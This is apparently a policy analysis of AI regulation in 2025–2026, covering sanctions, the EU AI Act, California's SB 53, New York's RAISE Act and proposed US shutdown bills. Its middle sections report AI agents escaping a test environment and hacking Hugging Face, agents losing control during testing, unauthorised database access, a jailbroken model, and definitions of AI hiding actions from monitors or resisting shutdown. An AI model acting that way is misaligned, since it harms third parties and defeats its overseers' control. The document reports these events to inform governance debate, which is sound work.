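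The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how sanctioning a few people can make organisations wary of dealing with others. President Donald Trump's order of February 2025 named the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, but not the court itself. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Closing Khan's account may have been compliance, since the order forbade Americans to provide him with services. The Associated Press also reported that some organisations had stopped working with the court altogether and that one would not even answer its emails, which is harder to explain as compliance.

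Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned that August, later told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts for shopping, payments and travel, and that some banks outside the United States had also turned him away. The American order did not generally bind those banks, but they may have worried about losing access to dollars. By October 2025 the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product. The court itself had never been sanctioned, but it could not be sure how its suppliers would react if it were.

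These cases show that over-compliance happens, but not how common it is. Companies seldom announce that they have turned away a lawful customer, and an outsider usually cannot tell caution from an ordinary commercial decision. Strict liability is also not the only cause. In June, Anthropic shut Fable down for everyone under an export order, with the added threat of criminal charges. In all of these cases, the company could not easily tell who was covered.

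Sanctions on Moonshot would put many American companies in that position on the same day. Industry groups have complained about the burden the House bill would place on cloud providers. Just Security accepts the complaint and recommends periods for winding down existing business and general licences for activity the government does not mean to stop. Timing would matter a great deal, since OFAC took five weeks to explain that Americans could still share Tornado Cash's code, and by then GitHub had removed it.

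### The case for strict liability

A good defence of strict liability starts with how hard it is to prove what a company knew. The evidence is in the company's own emails and its employees' memories. An office with a few hundred staff can compare a bank record with a list of names, but it cannot search for that kind of evidence for every payment by every American business.

A rule that punished only knowing breaches would also reward companies for not looking. A cloud provider that never asked who its customers were could truthfully say it didn't know. Under strict liability, the same provider has a reason to buy screening software, ask about ownership and train its sales staff, and it can judge better than the government which of those is worth the money. Checking is often cheap. Anyone can search OFAC's published list for free, and a single search would have saved the start-up in the example.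 Under its guidelines, OFAC softens the rule by counting a serious compliance programme in a company's favour.

The Treasury's 2025 rules on investment in Chinese AI companies, also issued under IEEPA, do not impose strict liability. They apply only to investors who know, or have reason to know, the relevant facts. Investors who fail to make reasonable inquiries can still be liable. This standard removes most of the incentive to avoid inquiring, while sparing investors who inquired and were deceived. It suits investments, which are few and large and usually involve lawyers. It would be harder to apply to millions of small payments, because OFAC would have to decide what counted as a reasonable inquiry for each one.

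Strict liability therefore seems a reasonable rule for payments to a named developer, provided OFAC continues to treat honest mistakes leniently, but it is a poor rule for downloaded weights. A host cannot learn from the sanctions list whether a fine-tuned copy of K3 is blocked property or protected information, because no court has answered that legal question. Since the host has nothing further to check, the threat of a fine will mostly encourage it to delete the file. A general licence for copies already in circulation, issued on the same day as any sanctions, would remove most of that pressure while leaving Americans barred from paying Moonshot.

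## AI laws passed by legislatures

Legislatures have begun to use ordinary laws to place lasting duties on American companies that train frontier models in the United States, which no emergency order has done. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all make the largest developers plan for severe risks and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two American laws with a newer one in Illinois.

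None of these laws needs a declared emergency or yearly renewal, so there is good reason to expect them to outlast an executive order. But by December 2026 the EU had postponed a large part of its AI Act, and New York had rewritten its law before it took effect.

### Whom the laws cover and what they require

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

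The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is. A code of practice finalised in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies.

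SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's revoked order. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

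O'Melveny notes that these larger companies must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the thresholds and most of the duties in California's law. It gives developers less time to report an incident than California's does, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and write rules. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

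| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heaviest duties | $500 million |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
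| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Right to contest a penalty | Hearing before the decision; EU courts can then cancel or change a fine | Attorney general must win in court; ordinary appeals follow | Same as California |

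The penalties differ far more than the duties. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. California's penalties also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. California would require a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue to report incidents, but could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

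South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 after merging 19 bills, the first dating from mid-2024. The Act covers companies that develop AI or use it in their products, including foreign companies whose services affect Korean users. Larger foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not specify how many days companies have to report an incident. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a company can contest in court. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there has been little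 enforcement so far.

### From proposal to enforcement

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | April 2021 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Became law | August 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties on frontier developers begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Fines possible | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Proposal to first possible fine | 5 years 3 months | 12 months | 22 months |

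California was faster than the table suggests. SB 53 began as a narrower bill, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the duties on developers only on 9 July 2025, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 82 days later, and it took effect 176 days after the announcement. But the state had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September. He then convened the working group whose recommendations Wiener used. SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

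Even that pace compares reasonably well with the slower emergency programmes. The Treasury's rules on investment in China did not take effect for nearly 17 months, and Commerce took five years to issue its first ban under the 2019 communications order. Emergency powers are fast when an official names a target and forbids dealings with it, as with Tornado Cash. Creating a system of continuing duties is slower because officials must write definitions, thresholds and procedures, which takes them about as long as it takes legislators.

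The EU's five years are harder to defend, although if it had finished its law in 18 months, it would probably have had to start again to cover frontier models. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled on the present ones in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

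SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not cover the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

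In August, about ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that the company had opposed the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, contrasts the request with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. OpenAI may have wanted clearer duties after an embarrassing failure. It may also have expected new rules to cost smaller competitors proportionately more.

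California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the hack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it knew the models it was testing were dangerous but tested them in an environment they could escape from. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

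The complaint also shows how little the state knew. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta says it refused to give details of every incident. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A broader duty to report incidents would have given the state much of this information without a subpoena. No court has tested Bonta's allegations. OpenAI told Boone that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

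Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 does not let members of the public sue developers, so the groups rely on the unfair-competition law. That law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for organisations that no AI agent attacked.

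SB 53 came closest to being tested in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments in releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Breaking such a commitment can violate SB 53 because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI disputed the claim. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. The requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break.

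No frontier developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws by early December. The Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months earlier. It is therefore too early to tell whether companies would comply if a regulator pressed them, or how courts would interpret the statutes.

### Revisions before the rules took effect

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. For most of these systems, the duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus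 on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The delay spared companies from guessing what the rules meant, but it left those that had prepared on time with no advantage over those that had waited. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Public anger had grown after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban began to apply about 11 months later, on 2 December 2026. So the EU can tighten or loosen the Act in under a year.

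In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date to January 2027, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

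California's law has stayed closer to what Newsom signed, but legislators had made concessions before he signed it. Winshell (2025) found in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that they weakened the bill by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

These revisions weaken the claim that statutes last longer, at least if lasting means that the original duties survive. By December 2026, the oldest frontier duties in the table had been in force for only 16 months, about as long as Biden's reporting order lasted. The average IEEPA emergency lasts more than nine years. None of the three laws has been through a change of government.

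A statute is still harder to end than an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and Lutnick withdrew the June letter with another letter, but the Omnibus took eight months and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the EU's governments. A president also has less control over whether state laws are enforced. Trump could leave the TikTok statute unenforced because his own Justice Department was in charge of it, whereas California's voters elect their own attorney general. However, Congress can override a state law.

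### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US Constitution lets Congress displace state laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill at the end of the year.

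Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".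 State attorneys general would enforce the federal version.

The draft would have preserved much of what the state laws require of large developers, because its federal duties resemble California's. These duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The maximum penalty of $1 million a day could be much higher than California's if a violation continued.

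Critics objected mainly to the limit on future state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. The Hugging Face attack the following month supports his concern. California can widen its definition of a reportable incident by itself, but under the draft it would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to end. Developers could reasonably reply that each new state law might add another definition and another deadline for reporting the same event.

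On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would also override state laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text by then.

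None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Duties with no foreign party

SB 53 applies when a Californian company trains a model in an American data centre and uses it only in its own offices, but IEEPA almost certainly does not, because it requires a foreign interest. This difference matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where an American company's test went wrong and the danger came from the company's own monitoring and security.

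The state laws also impose continuing duties that don't depend on anyone identifying a threat. A developer has to update its safety framework, publish a report with each model and keep a channel for employees' complaints. IEEPA lets a president demand records about transactions with a foreign interest, but it has no equivalent of a published safety framework or protection for whistleblowers.

The EU's law is weaker on internal use. According to Mehta, models that laboratories use only for their own research and production are among the least regulated, because most duties apply only when a company puts a product on the market. The EU imposes some duties on models with systemic risk during development, but the Act largely does not cover a tool that a company never intends to sell. California's reports on internal use fill part of this gap, although they go to the state confidentially and do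 not require anyone's approval.

Mehta also notes that neither the Commerce Department's export office nor its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has legal authority to require AI developers to report incidents. For now, the duty to report serious incidents to government in the United States comes mainly from state law.

### Stopping a release

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets an official stop a company from releasing a model. Like Biden's reporting duty, they let the developer decide whether to release it. California's attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction under other laws, as Bonta did, but he has to prepare a case and persuade the judge before he gets one.

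The Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that does not comply. It can first evaluate the model and hold talks with the developer, and it must let the developer respond before imposing a fine. The Act was not written for orders that take effect at once, as the June letter did. If officials learned that a public model was helping attackers shut down hospitals, they would have to rely largely on the developer to act voluntarily the same day.

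Developers would often switch off a dangerous hosted model voluntarily, since they can do so in minutes and have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. The lack of a power to compel them matters most when a company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June.

### Is legislation too slow?

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, summarise two ideas about why new technology is hard to regulate. The "pacing problem" is that the structure of legal institutions makes them lag behind technological change. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Detailed rules can also lock early assumptions into law.

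SB 53 illustrates that last problem. Its drafters assumed in 2025 that a serious loss of control would involve injury or death, but ten months after Newsom signed it, hundreds of agents attacked a company without hurting anyone. Computing thresholds may also become outdated. DeepSeek's V3 fell below the computing limit for a ban in the Treasury's investment rules, and it would also fall below the EU's and California's thresholds. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but California's agencies can only recommend that the legislature change the state's.

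An emergency order is still subject to the Collingridge dilemma, because an official who acts within hours knows less about the harm than a legislature that has taken a year. The danger of the Fable 5 jailbreak, for instance, was still in dispute after Commerce acted on it. Speed is valuable when a mistake is easy to reverse, but 18 days without a product can put a small customer out of business.

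Part of the case for slower lawmaking is that it requires broader consent. The EU's AI Act needed approval from an elected parliament and a large majority of national governments. SB 53 went through public hearings and amendments and drew on a report from outside experts. By contrast, a single cabinet secretary signed the June letter, and the public learned of it from the company that received it.

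Advance notice also gives companies time to prepare. Developers had 94 days between Newsom's signing of SB 53 and the start of its first duties, and a year before the EU's rules on general-purpose models applied. Anthropic had no such period in June, which is why it shut out its American users too. Smaller companies can also see in advance, from the thresholds the legislatures set, that most duties do not apply to them.

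A public legislative process does not guarantee good rules. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which companies with a lot at stake shape rules more than the public does. The concessions in California and New York fit that theory. But companies and officials can also bargain over emergency measures, with fewer people watching. Anthropic made promises to the government before it got Fable 5 back, and the administration kept its review framework secret. Winshell could compare drafts of SB 53 to see what legislators had given up, but nobody outside the government can do the same with the review framework.

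Legislators also leave important choices to officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. An incident-reporting system needs staff who can understand reports and act on them, but a legislature can require reporting long before an agency has those staff.

Although Congress legislates slowly, it could decide in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, for how long and how a company may appeal, so that officials could act quickly in a crisis without improvising. The Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. A bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm.

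## Proposed laws for emergency shutdown of AI models

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let officials shut down an American company's AI model in an emergency. Neither bill would require a foreign interest or a presidential declaration. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Neither bill had become law by early December.

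### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The sponsors also complained in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June.

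The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update both definitions by rule every year, so officials could extend the law to smaller companies without new legislation.

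A covered company would need the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. A covered incident is one in which, outside structured testing, a system:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
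- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second of these requires harm. The last is very broad. The bill's examples include a system that changes safety restrictions without permission, so a programming agent that switched off a safety check to finish a job faster would arguably qualify.

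The homeland security secretary could order the company to act after determining that an incident had occurred. The secretary would work through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it could suspend one account or shut down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but with no deadline.

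The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Orders would have no expiry date, and the department would not have to state its conditions for lifting one. A company that fixed the fault in the third month would have missed both deadlines, and the bill provides no other procedure for ending the order.

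Civil penalties, imposed after a hearing, are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that defied an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the June controls, could owe up to $360 million.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the House from January.

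### Two incidents the bill might miss

The sponsors said their bill addressed the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown, but it probably would not have applied to either.

The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The government could reply that testing must take place in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. It would find it harder to explain how an unreleased model met the revenue test. A shutdown order would also have come too late, because the attack was over before OpenAI learned of it.

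Under the bill, the secretary may issue an order only after an incident "has occurred", so evidence that a model could help an attacker would not be enough. Lieu and Moran may have wanted to prevent shutdowns based on speculation. But this requirement means the bill would do little about the kind of danger that Commerce said it was responding to. In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported an attack that used it.

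### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, mostly concerns reporting and audits, but section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds for catastrophe as California's SB 53, which counts death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

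This bar is much higher than the one in the Kill Switch bill, but officials could act before anyone was hurt, and against a model still in training. Section 8 applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the government would have to share its evidence and justify the order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

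A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times with new findings. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order face up to ten years in prison.

This procedure is weakest at the start. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. A shutdown as long as the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the secretary would not have to publish it.

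Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. This would be a real limit on emergency powers, because under Justice Jackson's test a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. But section 8 would cover only restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on such a risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger of military-intelligence use, and a future secretary could avoid section 8 by citing the same danger.

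The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member, pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released the text by the end of that month.

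### Compulsory testing and a general pause

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government could keep an untested model off the market. Testing before release is much less useful when a danger emerges in a model that millions of people already use.

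Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader restriction in September 2026. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Officials could argue that some existing models already meet that definition. People who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

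| Bill | What the government could stop | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use of a large commercial model | After a covered incident | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release of an untested model | Before release | Until the developer submits it for testing |
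| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | As soon as the pause and ban apply | Until new rules exist; permanently for superintelligence |

### Sanders's "national emergency"

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He accepted that he might be wrong about the danger but would "rather be safe than sorry", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

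Bernie Sanders's speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September.

Sanders would need a new law to get the pause he wants, even if the president agreed with him and declared an emergency. A declaration would only make powers in existing statutes available, and IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement would still exempt an American laboratory training a model for itself.

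He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of both houses and start deciding which bills get votes. But Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto anything they pass, and an override would need many Republican votes. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills have a better chance of becoming law because they have Republican sponsors and would require much less.

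### Designing a shutdown power

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress needs to create both a body that can judge security claims and a legal power to act on its findings. Officials who lack that power use laws meant for other purposes, and they may act on unchecked claims if there is no credible evaluator.

Under Rasser's plan, an independent agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, and orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Three days is very short for testing a frontier model, but he points out that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had.

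That depends on having enough staff. He would build the agency around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 employees and received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

Published criteria would let developers know in advance what might lead to an order. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* would also require the government to show that a dangerous ability was not already available in open-weight or foreign models. That requirement might have prevented the June shutdown, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right. But if it were applied rigidly, one careless release could prevent the government from restricting any similar model. A better test would be how much easier the restricted model makes an attack.

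Both writers want remedies short of a shutdown. Rasser would answer a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring, and a more serious risk of misuse with limits on access and better record-keeping. Maldonado would have the government follow a practice from software security, telling the company about a flaw in confidence and giving it time to fix it before taking further action. The Kill Switch bill only asks the department to consider a graduated system when it writes its rules, although each order would have to be proportionate.

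None of these remedies can recall an open-weight model. Maldonado concludes that any evaluation of such models must happen before release. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to altered versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, not unconnected people who have already downloaded the weights.

The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever law the president uses. The override would be weak if the president could veto it, as with the procedure for ending an emergency. Congress would have more control if orders expired after a fixed period, such as six months, unless Congress extended them by law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can keep renewing an order without asking Congress.

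### First Amendment safeguards

Courts have not settled whether providing a model's answers counts as speech. If it does, a law that requires official permission to release the model could be a prior restraint. A careful drafter would therefore assume that some applications of the law will face a free speech challenge.

The strictest requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a state censorship board. The Court held that officials may block a film without a judge's ruling only for a short, fixed time, and that the judge must then decide promptly. The censor must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The judges who first ruled for Daniel Bernstein found fault with the encryption rules for similar reasons.

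Neither House bill meets these requirements. Both leave it to the developer to start the court case, and the FRONTIER Act could delay most judicial review for weeks. But *Freedman* may not apply to every shutdown. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large park events without providing those safeguards, because the rules did not depend on anyone's message. The city needed only clear standards and a way for applicants to go to court.

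An order to stop an agent that is breaking into computers resembles the park rules, since officials do not care what the agent is expressing. An order against a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon is closer to censorship, because the danger comes from the content of its answers. The FRONTIER Act covers both cases, but it excludes information the public can already get elsewhere.

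Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by barring orders based on a model's political answers or its developer's public statements. It could also require the government to ask a judge to confirm any shutdown within a few days. The order could still take effect immediately, and the government could show classified evidence to the judge in private.

The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims also needs clearer wording. It covers claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover claims that the secretary used a valid law to punish a developer for criticism, as Anthropic argued in its case against the Pentagon. A court might read the exception broadly enough to include such claims, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

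### The risk of political abuse

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) objected that the Kill Switch bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the secretary must find that an incident has occurred and the company can go to court. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a hostile official could probably find an incident at most large developers.

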